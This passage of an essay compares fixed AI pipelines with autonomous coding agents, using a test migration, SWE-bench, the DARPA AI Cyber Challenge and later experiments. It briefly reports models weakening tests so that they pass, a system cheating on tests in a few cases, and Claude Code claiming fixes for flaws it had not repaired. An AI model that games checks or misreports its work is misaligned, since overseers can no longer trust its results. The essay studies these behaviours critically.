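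The three companies' estimates of manual work vary widely, so the savings calculated from them are uncertain. With a working year of 2,000 hours, Airbnb's estimate implies 50 minutes of manual work per file. Slack's estimate of 10,000 hours for 15,000 tests implies about four and a half hours per file, and Asana's implies ten. Some of Asana's files may well be harder, and the wider job would take longer. But if Asana had assumed the same time per file as Airbnb, its estimate would have been about half a million dollars, and the saving from the same work by the agents would have looked a twelfth as large.

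None of this affects the comparison between the pipeline and the agents, which depends on what each required. But "five years in two weeks" doesn't measure the autonomy premium, because nobody was working on the migration for much of the five years.

### What else could explain the difference

The most obvious confounder is the difference in models. Airbnb did its work in 2024. Orosz notes that even in March 2025, when Airbnb published its account, the leading coding model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Asana's engineers could choose from models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. A 2026 model in Airbnb's retry loop would surely convert more than 75% of the files on the first run, and it might remove most of the four days of tuning and the week of manual work.

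Better models also make pipelines easier to build, as Drexler expected for structured services. An engineer in 2026 can ask a coding agent to write the step sequence, the retry loop and the tracking tool. If that takes two days instead of four weeks, most of the agents' advantage in setup disappears. Some of it would remain, because someone still has to work out which related files the model needs and notice when its answer is wrong.

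But the five-sentence prompt probably would not have worked in 2024. Asana tried language models on this migration that year, and by the time it turned to Codex it had converted about a quarter of its 4,000 or more files. Progress was slow partly because the migration was a low priority, so this isn't a clean test of old models against new ones. Still, agents seem to have needed better models more than pipelines did, since Airbnb's pipeline already worked with the older ones.

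That first quarter could skew the comparison in either direction. Asana had begun with the files that were easiest to convert or that engineers changed most often, so the agents may have been left with harder ones. But they also had about a thousand finished examples to work from. Ubilla told Orosz that much of the earlier phase went into making good tests easier to write, by improving the test data and the stand-ins that tests use for other parts of the system. Asana credits this groundwork for the success of such a short prompt, and its engineers cite OpenAI's *Harness engineering*, an essay that describes an engineer's main job with agents as designing environments and building feedback loops. The week and a half therefore leaves out some of the setup work. Airbnb also had earlier work to build on, since it had written its new tests in React Testing Library since 2020, but how that compares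 with Asana's preparation is unknown.

All of these accounts also come from people with a reason to report success. OpenAI sells Codex, and Asana published its post as part of a partnership with OpenAI. Covey-Brandt described his own team's project on his employer's engineering blog. Companies seldom write about migrations that failed because of an AI system, so successful cases of both kinds are over-represented. Slack, to its credit, published the 22% figure alongside the 80%.

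The quality of the converted tests is the hardest thing to judge from outside. Tests usually provide an automatic check on code, but here the tests themselves were being changed. A model can make a failing test pass by making it check less. If an old test confirms that a form rejects a bad email address and the new one confirms only that the form appears, the new test will still pass Jest, the linter and the compiler. Airbnb says it preserved its code coverage, the share of the product's code that runs during testing, but the weakened test might run as much code as the old one. Asana found that its agents copied awkward patterns as readily as good ones. HubSpot's engineers decided against using AI for their own migration partly because they wanted to rethink their tests and doubted they would like the AI's output as much.

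### What a fair rerun would hold constant

A company with a few thousand old tests could run the experiment without much difficulty. It would make two identical copies of one codebase and convert the same files in both, using a pipeline in one and agents in the other. Both would use the same model and settings, the same checks, the same spending limit and the same number of files in progress at once. If the agents were allowed to change the components as well as the tests, the pipeline should be too.

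Setup time needs the most care. Two teams of similar skill would have to start from scratch and log every hour, including time spent fixing slow tools and outdated documents. The pipeline team should be free to use AI to write its code. Reporting the totals at both 100 and 3,000 files would show at what size, if any, the pipeline saves enough time to make up for its setup.

Reviewers should then judge the results without knowing which system produced them. Engineers could also plant faults in the product, such as a form that accepts bad addresses, and count how many the old and new tests each catch. This would expose tests that pass only because they no longer check anything.

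Researchers have already done parts of this on a smaller scale. *Testing Framework Migration with Large Language Models* (2026) ran the same 40 migrations with two models, three prompt styles and two randomness settings, for 480 requests. This separates the effect of the model from the effect of the prompt, but every request was a single call, so there was no agent to compare. *Workflows vs Agents for Code Translation* (2025) comes closer because it tested an expert-designed sequence and an agentic version on the same translation task. With a fairly small model of 30 billion parameters, letting the model decide when to use its syntax-repair tools raised the share of programs that reached simulation from 72.1% to 95.3%. The researchers attribute the gain to shorter prompts, which left out retrieved material the model didn't need, but they did not test that explanation directly. If they are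 right, a fixed pipeline that filtered its material better might recover some of the difference.

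## Agentless: repairing software bugs in three fixed stages

Airbnb and Asana used different models on different code, two years apart. Bug repair allows a closer comparison, because dozens of systems have tried to fix the same bugs, often with the same model. Most were tested on SWE-bench, which researchers built from real bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. For each task, a system receives one report and the project's code from before the bug was fixed. It has to produce a patch, a set of changes to that code.

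The patch must then pass the project's own tests, both those that failed because of the bug and those that passed before. The system does not see the tests for the bug. The grading is strict, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that a patch with the right idea can fail because it renamed a method.

Fixed pipelines and agents both go from bug report to patch without human help, so human help can't explain differences in their scores. Those differences can come from whether the steps are fixed or chosen by an agent, but also from the model, the quality of the engineering and the money spent on each bug.

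The full benchmark has 2,294 tasks, but most published results use a smaller set. SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 that human annotators checked for fairness, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*. Most of the 500 are small repairs, and only 45 would take a programmer more than an hour.

### One bug, step by step

In 2024 most new systems for SWE-bench were agents. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked whether the task needed agents. Their system, Agentless, calls the model only at points the programmers set beforehand. It finds the faulty code, writes many patches and picks one.

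A bug in SQLFluff, a program that checks database queries for bad style, shows how this works. One of its rules tells users to replace the functions IFNULL and NVL with COALESCE. The warning named both functions, whichever one the user had written, and the bug report asked for a more specific message. Xia and colleagues print a test for this bug but don't follow it through the whole system, so the other steps here are an illustration.

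Agentless first shows the model the bug report and a list of the project's folders and files, without their contents. The model names the files most likely to need changes. Separately, code splits the files into short pieces and measures how similar each piece is to the report. Agentless then combines the model's choices with the files containing the closest matches to get three files. For SQLFluff, the right file is easy to guess because it is named after the rule.

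Agentless then gives the model an outline of those files, with the names of classes and functions but not the code inside them, and the model picks the parts to read in full. From those parts, it chooses the places to edit. Agentless runs this last step four times, because the answers vary, and keeps all four sets.

For each set, code extracts the chosen lines, plus ten lines on either side, and prompts the model for ten patches, making 40 in total. Each patch gives a piece of existing text and its replacement. One SQLFluff patch might change the message to name whichever function the user wrote, while another might delete "NVL" from it, which would be right only half the time.

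To choose between the patches, the model writes up to 40 versions of a test that should detect the bug. Code runs each version on the unrepaired program, discards any that fail to detect the bug, and keeps the most common of the rest. The SQLFluff test checks a query containing both functions and requires one warning that names IFNULL and another that names NVL, so the patch that deleted "NVL" would fail. Code also runs the project's existing tests and keeps the patches that break the fewest. It then strips comments and spacing differences from the surviving patches, counts identical ones, and submits the most common.

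Agentless's code runs many tests on the patches but never passes the results to the model. It uses them only to choose between finished patches, so Agentless lacks even the retry loop that Airbnb used.

### The results in 2024

Agentless fixed 96 of the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite with GPT-4o, at $0.70 per bug attempted. SWE-agent, an open-source agent, fixed 55 with the same model, at $2.53 per bug attempted. Counting the failed attempts, each successful repair cost about $2.20 with Agentless and $13.80 with SWE-agent. On SWE-bench Verified, Agentless fixed 38.8% of the bugs and SWE-agent fixed 23.2%.

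No open-source agent did better on Lite at the time, though the best commercial one reached 43%. Xia and colleagues argued that agents wasted calls on badly chosen actions and that, over 30 or 40 turns, one early mistake could throw off every later step. That is plausible, but SWE-agent's own design must explain some of the gap, because AutoCodeRover-v2, which they also count as an agent, fixed 92 bugs with GPT-4o, only four fewer than Agentless.

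OpenAI used Agentless to report the coding ability of GPT-4o and later of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering.

### The same model in both formats

The order reversed within a few months. When OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025, it reported that, on 477 of the Verified tasks, the model fixed 39% of bugs with Agentless and 61% with an internal set of tools. In the first section's example, a gain of 22 points would save slightly more human time than removing every approval.

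The table lists this result alongside others on SWE-bench Verified. Some of the scores come from *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of how developers build systems around models.

| Model | Agentless | Agent loop | Agent's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 23.2% | −15.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.8% | 53.0% | 2.2 |
| o3-mini | 39% | 61% | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 * | 40.8% | 54.6% | 13.8 |
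| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) * | 36.6% | 38.8% | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-235B * | 39.4% | 34.4% | −5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 * | 53.0% | 67.6% to 73.2% | 14.6 to 20.2 |

\* A cut-down version of Agentless that writes one patch and runs no tests.

The cut-down version probably understates what Agentless could do with the last four models, because it leaves out sampling and selection. The o3-mini comparison is uneven for a different reason: OpenAI describes its internal tools as representing the most it could get out of the model, while Agentless was an outside system it had adopted. Claude Opus 4's two agent scores differ by more than five points solely because of their different agent loops and reasoning settings. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair*, warn that results reported under the same benchmark name often use different test sets, numbers of attempts and other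 rules, so many of them cannot be ranked.

Even so, the differences between models are too large to dismiss. Letting the model direct the work raised some models' scores by 14 points or more and lowered others, including GPT-4o's, which fell by almost 16. The most likely reason is training. By 2025 several developers were training models on long sequences of tool use, and models without that training perform poorly as agents.

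Training can favour the pipeline as well. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia used the Agentless format to train small models. The format suits training because each stage is a single prompt with a single answer, so developers can train and score the model on each stage separately. Their model with 14 billion parameters fixed 43.1% of the Verified bugs in that format, compared with 27.4% for Qwen3-14B, a model of the same size and family. The difference of almost 16 points is about as large as the agents' lead with GPT-4.1. Comparing agents and pipelines on a model trained for only one format therefore measures the effect of the training as well as the control flow.

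*Kimi-Dev* (2025) combines the two approaches. It trained a model to write patches and tests in the Agentless manner, and the model fixed 60.4% of the Verified bugs, the best result for an open model at the time. The paper presents this training as a foundation for agents, so skills learned in the fixed stages may carry over when the model chooses its own steps.

### What an agent can do that Agentless cannot

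Agentless narrows its search and never widens it. The three files it picked included the right one for 81.7% of the bugs in Lite. The functions the model then picked from the outlines included all the code that needed editing for 58.3% of the bugs, and each of the four sets of exact places it picked next did so for only about 49%. Some bugs have a valid repair elsewhere, but in most of the other cases where a set misses needed code, all ten patches for that set change the wrong code.

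An agent can search again if it first looks in the wrong files. Suppose SQLFluff had built its warnings in a shared file that the bug report did not mention. An agent could search the whole project for the warning's text, find the shared file and start again from there. Agentless has no second search, so the model would have to work with the three files it had. The results of Xia and colleagues fit this explanation. Agentless roughly matched the commercial agents when the report gave some clue to the bug's location, but did worse when it gave none.

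An agent can also run the program and read the output. It may discover that the bug appears only with empty input, or that its repair has broken something else. An agent can retry failed edits too. In Anthropic's agent for SWE-bench, an edit fails if the text it should replace doesn't appear exactly once in the file, but the model sees an error message and can try again. In Agentless, a patch whose search text doesn't match is wasted.

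Running tests may matter less to strong models than one would expect. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-5.5, working as an agent but told not to run tests, fixed 380 of 470 SWE-bench Verified bugs (81%). The same model scored 82.6% in a simple agent loop that could run anything, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard from the testing company Vals AI. The first experiment used a very high reasoning setting, which may have partly made up for not running tests. But if the comparison is even roughly right, freedom to search and read probably contributes more to a modern agent's success than freedom to test.

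Feedback from tests doesn't require an agent, as Airbnb's retry loop showed. *PatchPilot* (2025) describes a more elaborate repair system with fixed stages, including one that refines a patch after checking it. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it fixed 53.6% of the Verified bugs at $0.99 each, about three points more than Agentless and level with OpenHands, the best agent loop using that model. Part of the gap between Agentless and agents therefore comes from Agentless's lack of feedback.

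### How far more patches can go

A pipeline can make up for weaker attempts by making more of them. If each patch has a probability *p* of being right, and the patches succeed or fail independently, the probability that at least one of *k* patches is right is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Here *p* refers to a single patch. The formula subtracts from 1 the chance that all *k* patches are wrong.

| Chance that one patch is right | 10 patches | 40 patches |
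|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 33% |
| 10% | 65% | 98.5% |
| 30% | 97% | over 99.9% |

The gains are large, and they take little extra time because the patches don't depend on one another. Agentless can generate all 40 at once, while an agent has to finish one step before it chooses the next. The stages would also suit the batch services described earlier, with one batch per stage covering every bug in the set.

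But the formula applies to one bug at a time, and *p* varies widely between bugs. If every patch had a 20% chance of fixing any bug in Lite, 40 patches would include a correct one for practically all 300 bugs. Agentless produced a correct patch for 126. For many of the others, *p* must have been close to zero, often because the model was editing the wrong code, and more patches to the wrong code would not help. The patches are also not fully independent, since ten of them share each set of locations and any mistake in it.

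Agentless generated a correct patch for 126 bugs but selected one for only 96 of them, so selection lost almost a quarter of the possible repairs. Voting alone gave 77 correct repairs. Filtering with the project's existing tests raised that to 81, and adding tests written by the model raised it to 96.

Voting works badly on the bugs where extra patches should help most. If each patch has a 10% chance of being right, about four of the 40 will be correct. If eight others share the same mistake, voting will select the wrong patch, and generating 400 patches would only make that more likely. Agentless's results did not improve beyond about 40 patches.

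A good test would identify the four correct patches, but the model's tests were often bad. For 213 of the 300 tasks, the model produced a test that seemed to detect the bug. When Xia and colleagues ran those tests on the developers' own repairs, only 94 showed that the bug was fixed. The rest would have rejected a correct patch, so Agentless ignores the new test if no patch passes it.

Better selection among candidate patches can still improve results considerably. Wang and colleagues raised their 14-billion-parameter model's score from 43.1% to 53.8% by using more computing on each bug to generate many candidate patches and choose between them. But agents can also make repeated attempts, so a fair comparison would give the pipeline and the agent the same amount of computing.

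### TDFlow: fixed stages with agents inside

In *TDFlow*, Han, Maddikayala and colleagues (2025) removed the selection problem by giving several systems the human-written tests that SWE-bench normally hides. All the systems used GPT-4.1 on SWE-bench Lite. Agentless fixed 61.0% of the bugs at $0.53 each, SWE-agent fixed 49.0% at $0.89, and OpenHands fixed 47.8% at $1.32. However, OpenHands crashed on many tasks, and its score covers only 201 tasks.

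Agentless, a pipeline from 2024, beat two agents by 12 points or more, even though the model it used does better as an agent in the earlier table. Han and colleagues attribute this to the 40 patches, since Agentless could run each one against a reliable test and submit any that passed. The agents could also run the tests, but each made only one attempt. SWE-agent might well have won with 40 attempts, but they would have cost about $36 a bug. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* also concludes that structured pipelines can beat freer agents when the goal is narrow and a program can check success.

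Their own system, TDFlow, combines the two kinds of control. Code sets the order of the stages, and an agent does the work inside each one. One agent explores the project and proposes a patch, but can't edit files or run anything. Code applies the patch and runs the tests. For each test that fails, a separate agent investigates with a debugger (a tool that pauses a program for inspection) and writes a report. The first agent reads the reports and proposes a new patch, and the cycle runs for up to ten rounds.

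With GPT-4.1 and the human-written tests, TDFlow fixed 88.8% of the Lite bugs at $1.51 each. That score excludes 22 tasks that it could not run. Counting them as failures lowers the score to about 82%, still far ahead of Agentless. Three programmers read the patches and found only seven cases where the system had cheated to pass a test, across 800 tasks in Lite and Verified.

With GPT-5 and human-written tests, TDFlow scored 94.3% on SWE-bench Verified, and 87.2% without its debugging agents. When it had to write its own tests, using Claude Sonnet 4, its score fell to 68.0% and it cost four times as much. Vals AI measured 69.0% for GPT-5 in a simple agent loop. So without good tests, TDFlow's fixed stages did no better than letting the model direct itself.

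Han and colleagues conclude that writing tests is the main remaining obstacle, noting that TDFlow fixed 93.3% of bugs when all of its own tests were valid. That figure probably overstates the system's ability, since a bug that is easy to test is often easy to repair. Human-written tests also reveal details that a bug report may leave out, such as the exact wording of an error message. If a programmer spends ten minutes writing a test for each bug, the total time grows with the number of bugs, as it does with approvals, although the programmer can write the tests before the run.

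### Who holds the record now

Agents hold the top scores on SWE-bench Verified. On Vals AI's September 2026 list, Claude Opus 5 leads with 97.0%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro with 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 96.2%. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores are so close to the maximum.

All three used mini-SWE-agent, a program of roughly 100 lines that gives the model a command line and lets it decide everything else. More elaborate agents did no better. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% with mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, while GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% with mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% with OpenAI's Codex. The model's own choices seem to have replaced much of the engineering that people once put into these systems.

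However, the list doesn't show that agents beat pipelines, because Vals AI deliberately runs nearly every model through the same loop to compare models, and SWE-bench does the same in one of its rankings. In the survey's table, the newest model with an Agentless score is DeepSeek V3, from December 2024. A gap of 14 to 22 points in 2025 is weak evidence of the gap today, because a model that needs fewer attempts to write a good patch would improve the pipeline too.

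Agentless has lost its price advantage, mainly because models have become much cheaper. Working as an agent, GPT-5.6 Luna fixes 93.0% of the Verified bugs for $0.04 each, compared with $0.70 for Agentless with GPT-4o. Agentless still needs far less computing. It used about 78,000 tokens a bug on Lite, while the three leading agents use between about 510,000 and 1.1 million on Verified. But when an agent costs $0.04 a bug, few companies would build a pipeline to save part of that.

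## The AI Cyber Challenge: seven systems with no human help

Agentless and its rivals each worked on one previously reported bug at a time. The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that the US military research agency DARPA held from 2023 to 2025, required much longer unattended runs. In the August 2025 final, seven systems spent almost six days finding and repairing security flaws in real software. DARPA banned all human intervention during the run, so, as on SWE-bench, human help can't explain any difference in score.

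### The rules of the final

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the finalists' code and the competition records, and questioned the organisers and teams. The final lasted about 143 hours, in seven phases, and covered 53 software projects made from open-source programs such as Wireshark, which inspects network traffic. Five projects did not count towards the score, and the other 48 contained 63 flaws, most planted by the organisers. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on model calls.

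A system earned up to two points for proving that a flaw was real and up to six for a patch that removed it without breaking the program. It could gain up to seven more for correctly linking its findings about a flaw, or lose up to seven for a wrong link. The points for proofs and patches fell over time, reaching half at the deadline. The organisers also cut a system's score on any project where many of its submissions were wrong. The cut was negligible at 90% accuracy, 6% at 50%, and 13% at 40%.

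Together the seven systems found 54 of the 63 flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found real flaws that the organisers didn't know about. Zhang and colleagues count 25 of these, 12 of which the systems patched.

### Buttercup, RoboDuck and Atlantis

Trail of Bits, a New York security company, built Buttercup around stages that its experts laid out in advance. A conventional testing program looks for crashes, and a model suggests extra test inputs. Four agents then work on each crash in sequence. The first looks for the cause, the second plans a fix, the third writes the patch, and the fourth studies failed attempts and suggests corrections. The team avoided the most expensive reasoning models because it believed mid-tier models were good enough for well-defined subtasks.

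Buttercup is therefore only partly a fixed pipeline. Its code sets the order of the stages, and agents do much of the work inside them, as in TDFlow. All seven finalists let a model search the codebase on its own while it worked on a patch.

RoboDuck, from the American and South Korean security company Theori, gave agents as much freedom as possible. Agents investigated suspected flaws, proved them and wrote the patches, while conventional testing served mainly as a backup. But many parts of the system were fixed (Theori, 2025). Code sent each promising flaw to be proved and patched at the same time. It also started three models on the same proof and stopped the other two when one succeeded.

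Theori searched whole programs with single model calls because the programs were too large for agents to read through. This search could produce tens of thousands of suspected flaws, most of them false. Another single call, at about $0.001, rated how likely each flaw was to be real, and an agent then examined at most the top fifth, at about $0.50 each. For 10,000 suspected flaws, these two steps would cost up to about $1,010, compared with $5,000 if an agent examined every one. Theori's design was the most agent-based in the final, but it still used something close to batch inference where there were a great many items.

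Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, built Atlantis to run many methods side by side, and included any method that found something the others missed. Its eight patching agents included SWE-agent, which Agentless had beaten in 2024. Some agents followed largely fixed steps and others planned their own. Atlantis stopped work on a flaw once any agent produced a patch that passed its checks.

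### The near tie for second place

The table combines scores and submission records from Zhang and colleagues with spending figures from Trail of Bits (2025).

| | Buttercup | RoboDuck | Atlantis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 219.4 | 210.7 | 392.8 |
| Score before accuracy penalties (calculated) | 220.0 | 227.0 | 393.2 |
| Correct proofs of flaws (calculated) | 28 of 31 | 34 of 55 | 43 of 43 |
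| Correct patches (calculated) | 19 of 24 | 20 of 63 | 31 of 37 |
| Spending on model calls | $21,100 | $11,500 | $29,400 |
| Spending on computing | $18,500 | $20,300 | $73,900 |
| Cost per point | $181 | $151 | $263 |

RoboDuck led Buttercup by seven points before the accuracy penalties and trailed by 8.7 after them. Promptly proving and patching a single flaw earned up to eight points, so one more success could have nearly closed the gap.

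Most of RoboDuck's 43 wrong patches came in bursts on one or two projects. Zhang and colleagues suspect that RoboDuck generated patches in parallel without filtering out enough duplicates. Theori could have limited the duplicates with a stricter rule in ordinary code, without changing the agents or reducing their freedom.

Both systems also stopped working partway through. Buttercup largely stopped scoring after the third of the seven phases, and RoboDuck after the fourth. Buttercup therefore earned a similar total in less time, which might mean it was the better system while it was working. However, each phase had different projects, and nobody knows how either system would have done on the rest.

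The two systems also used different models. Buttercup spent nearly all its model budget on Anthropic's models. RoboDuck spent most of its budget on OpenAI's, including the reasoning model o3, one of the three models that wrote its proofs. The teams also differed in skill, strategy and the quality of their supporting code, so the near tie doesn't show that well-designed stages can make up for weaker models.

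The costs are just as hard to interpret. RoboDuck spent about half as much on model calls as Buttercup, though agents usually need more calls than fixed designs. But spending did not affect the score, so teams had little reason to save within their budgets. The cost per point also excludes setup work. Each finalist received $2 million for the last year of development. For Buttercup, that is about $9,100 a point, fifty times its running cost per point. AI may already be reducing that setup work. FuzzingBrain, whose small team had AI write over 90% of its code, came fourth with 153.7 points.

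DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. The seven teams spent about $355,000 in total, or over $950 per system for each of the 53 projects, so DARPA must have counted tasks differently.

Atlantis's large lead is weaker evidence for its design than it seems, because the system kept working through all seven phases and gained most of its advantage from the third phase onwards, when other systems were failing. Running many methods may well have helped, but the scores don't show how much of the lead came from that and how much from staying in operation.

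The contest is weak evidence on whether fixed stages or agents work better, because only seven systems competed, each ran once, and there were several breakdowns. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test each technique separately under equal conditions. Many of them also belonged to the winner, Team Atlanta, which helped fund the study, though their emphasis on reliability over technical skill does little to flatter the team. The contest is much better evidence that systems of both kinds can find and repair flaws in large programs for days without help.

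### Six days without an engineer

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to stability. Their best guess is that the same project, a version of Wireshark in the third phase, brought down both Buttercup and RoboDuck. It needed about a terabyte of disk space because it produced 47 test programs of nearly 21 gigabytes each. RoboDuck may also have failed to clear away earlier projects. The surviving logs are too incomplete to confirm the cause, but an engineer on duty could probably have freed some space and restarted either system.

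Other systems had different faults. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered, leaving it with 9.6 points. BugBuster proved 41 flaws, more than any system except Atlantis, but it lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission code. Even Atlantis failed on every project based on Apache POI, a library for reading Microsoft Office files, although its monitoring signals still showed it as running. Those projects contained seven of the 63 flaws.

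The human-time formula in the first section holds only if each failure affects a single item. A fault that stops the whole system also prevents it from finishing every later item. Suppose a system works through 48 projects in order, and each has a 2% chance of stopping it for good. The chance that it finishes all 48 is 0.98^48, or about 38%, and on average it finishes about 30. If somebody restarts it after each failure, it loses about one project on average instead of about 18.

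RoboDuck let agents choose the steps and Buttercup used fixed stages, but neither design protected against this. Both systems depended on ordinary code to start jobs, manage disks and submit results. Theori reports that the main failures it had to fix during development were in this supporting code. It also chose a fixed set of machines over one that would grow and shrink with demand, partly because no engineer could watch the system during the final.

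Better engineering and code that restarts stalled programs can prevent many of these failures, but only those a developer has foreseen. An agent might be able to diagnose an unfamiliar fault and decide which files are safe to delete. No team tried using models to make its supporting code more robust in general, so the contest cannot show whether this would have worked. An agent with permission to delete files and restart jobs could also do a lot of damage.

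Settings that made sense for the whole run could work badly for individual projects. Atlantis allowed 30 minutes per flaw because it had to handle dozens of projects at once. For one flaw in Wireshark, building the program took most of that time, and Atlantis never fixed the flaw. One of Atlantis's patching agents later fixed it in the laboratory.

### Basic methods under laboratory conditions

Zhang and colleagues also tested simple methods without the pressures of the contest. Conventional automatic testing, with no language model, found 34 of the 63 flaws. They gave two agents a proof of each flaw and three runs to repair it. MultiRetrieval, a minimal agent from Atlantis that searches the code, writes a patch and tries again if it fails, correctly repaired 31. The general-purpose Claude Code repaired 33.

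Both systems are agents, one small and specialised and the other large and general, so the result doesn't show how either compares with a fixed pipeline. It does suggest, as mini-SWE-agent's scores did, that an agent doesn't need much software around it. MultiRetrieval repaired as many flaws as all of Atlantis's patching agents together did in the final, although Atlantis had to find the flaws first and divide its time and computers among many projects.

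The researchers conclude from these tests that a system that reliably applied such basic methods would have ranked in the top three. That is plausible, but nobody has run such a system through the whole contest. To place third, it would have needed to beat only RoboDuck's 210.7 points, which RoboDuck scored despite breaking down.

The laboratory tests also showed that wrong patches can pass automatic checks. Claude Code produced patches for 53 flaws, all of which passed every automatic check, but human reviewers found that 20 of them, more than a third, were wrong. For MultiRetrieval, 26 of 57 were wrong. One patch to an image library stopped a crash but gave the wrong colours along the edges of pictures, which the existing tests did not detect. Claude Code's model calls cost about $120, while reviewing its patches took one person-week, by far the larger expense.

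### Adding a fixed pipeline to the comparison

*A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) included the fixed pipeline missing from those tests. The researchers, several of whom had worked on FuzzingBrain, compared designs on 19 Java flaws from the contest's collection. Their pipeline finds the relevant functions, then writes and tests patches in a retry loop. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pipeline repaired 10 flaws, a specialised agent repaired 13 and Claude Code repaired 16. With GPT-5, the pipeline and the specialised agent each repaired 12.

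The specialised agent thus lost its advantage when the model changed, and with only 19 flaws, a difference of three could easily be chance. Claude Code's lead of six over the pipeline is less likely to be chance. But Claude Code used about six times as many tokens as the pipeline on the nine flaws that both repaired with Sonnet 4.5, and the scores come only from automatic tests.

Claude Code reported success on all 19 flaws, including the three it had failed to repair. In one of those cases, it stopped after its first change without testing the patch against all the available proofs. The fixed pipeline repaired that flaw with both models. Its code runs that test after every patch, whether or not the model reports that the work is finished. A developer could combine the two by letting an agent choose its steps and having code decide when to accept its work.

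### The same flaws with newer models

All seven finalists agreed to release their systems as open source, and Trail of Bits offers a version of Buttercup that runs on a laptop. Team Atlanta's follow-up, *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), tests coding agents rather than the complete systems on flaws from the contest. The team tried ten combinations of model and agent software, all current in February 2026, on the same 63 flaws. They gave each agent a crash to start from and up to three attempts, then reviewed all 630 results by hand.

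The best combinations of model and agent software repaired about 45 flaws and the weakest about 36, compared with 33 for Claude Code with a 2025 model. Among patches that passed the automatic checks, the share that were wrong fell from about 38% to about 20% for the best combinations but stayed near 40% for the weakest. The model generally mattered more than the agent software. Each combination ran only once, so small differences between them mean little.

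These gains probably carry over to the patching parts of the released systems, which could also use the newer models. But a complete system would still have to find the flaws and keep itself running, and better patching wouldn't fix problems such as a full disk.

Team Atlanta also tested a simpler version of the idea behind Atlantis, in which several agents wrote patches for the same flaw and another agent chose between the ones that passed the checks. The chosen patches were correct at least as often as those of the best single agent in the group. Three candidates were usually enough, and more raised the cost without reliably improving the results. The agents chose their own steps while writing and comparing patches, but a short fixed script could start them and collect their work.

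## Experiments that keep the model and change who directs the steps

The finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge used different models, and each ran only once. Several experiments from 2026 allow closer comparisons. In these, an agent and a system with fixed steps worked unattended on the same items, in most cases using the same model.

### Repairing research code

Social scientists often publish the code behind their results, but much of it fails on another computer. In *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science*, Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier (2026) made 130 test cases by breaking the working code of five studies. The simplest faults were wrong file paths, missing packages and typos. In the hardest cases, whole functions were missing, and the model had to work out from the article what they should do. A repair counted only if the script ran and reproduced the original results.

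The fixed system was a retry loop in which code ran the broken script, sent the model the script and the error log, ran the corrected version, and tried again up to five times. The fullest prompt also included the article and the study's other scripts. The researchers then put the same model, Qwen3-Coder, into two coding agents, OpenCode and Claude Code. Each agent had up to 20 minutes per case to look through the files, edit them and run the analysis.

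| Type of fault | Retry loop, fullest prompt | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 52.9% | 81.5% | 96.3% |
| Intermediate | 55.3% | 76.9% | 91.7% |
| Missing logic | 54.2% | 69.2% | 82.1% |

Shah and colleagues' figures show Claude Code leading by 43 points on the simple faults and by 28 on the hardest, although they conclude that agents gained most on complex failures. The lead was probably larger on simple faults because a wrong file path is easy to correct if you can list the files in the folder. The agents could do that, while the model in the retry loop had only the scripts, the article and the error log. A programmer could add a file list to every prompt with a line or two of code, without letting the model choose any steps. So some of the agents' lead probably comes from information that a better pipeline could also supply.

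The agents' lead may also be smaller than it looks, because their results probably leave out some cases, which could have been failures. Most of the percentages reported for the retry loop match whole numbers of cases in groups of 34, 47 and 49, which add up to 130, though the 54.2% above fits a group of 48 rather than 49. None of the agents' percentages fit groups of those sizes. On the simple faults, for instance, both agents' scores fit a group of 27.

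The choice of agent also mattered. Claude Code beat OpenCode by 13 to 15 points with the same model and the same freedom. The retry loop with a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, repaired 73.5% of the hardest cases, slightly more than OpenCode with Qwen3-Coder. Shah and colleagues don't report costs, so we can't tell how much more computation the agents used.

### Finding the way through a building

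Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Agents Take Control*, tested models on 100 routes through simulated buildings made from 3D scans of real ones. Each route comes with directions such as "leave the bedroom, turn left and wait by the stairs". The model succeeds if it signals that it has arrived when it is within three metres of the destination. A human volunteer succeeded on 94 of the routes.

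The agent had two tools. One returned a picture from a forward-facing camera, and the other moved the robot 25 centimetres forward or turned it 15 degrees. The model decided when to look, how far to go and when to stop, with a limit of 500 movements.

The researchers compared this agent with two fixed workflows, SmartWay and O2C-Nav, on the same routes and with the same models. Both workflows include a module that suggests waypoints, which are nearby spots the robot could walk to. In a separate test, the agent could move only to waypoints suggested by the type of module that SmartWay uses.

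| Model | Agent, small movements | Agent, waypoints | SmartWay | O2C-Nav |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 40% | not tested | 38% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 67% | 49% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 | 57% | 73% | 45% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 70% | not tested | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | not tested | 59% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 84% | 65% | 69% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83% | 81% | 62% | 62% |

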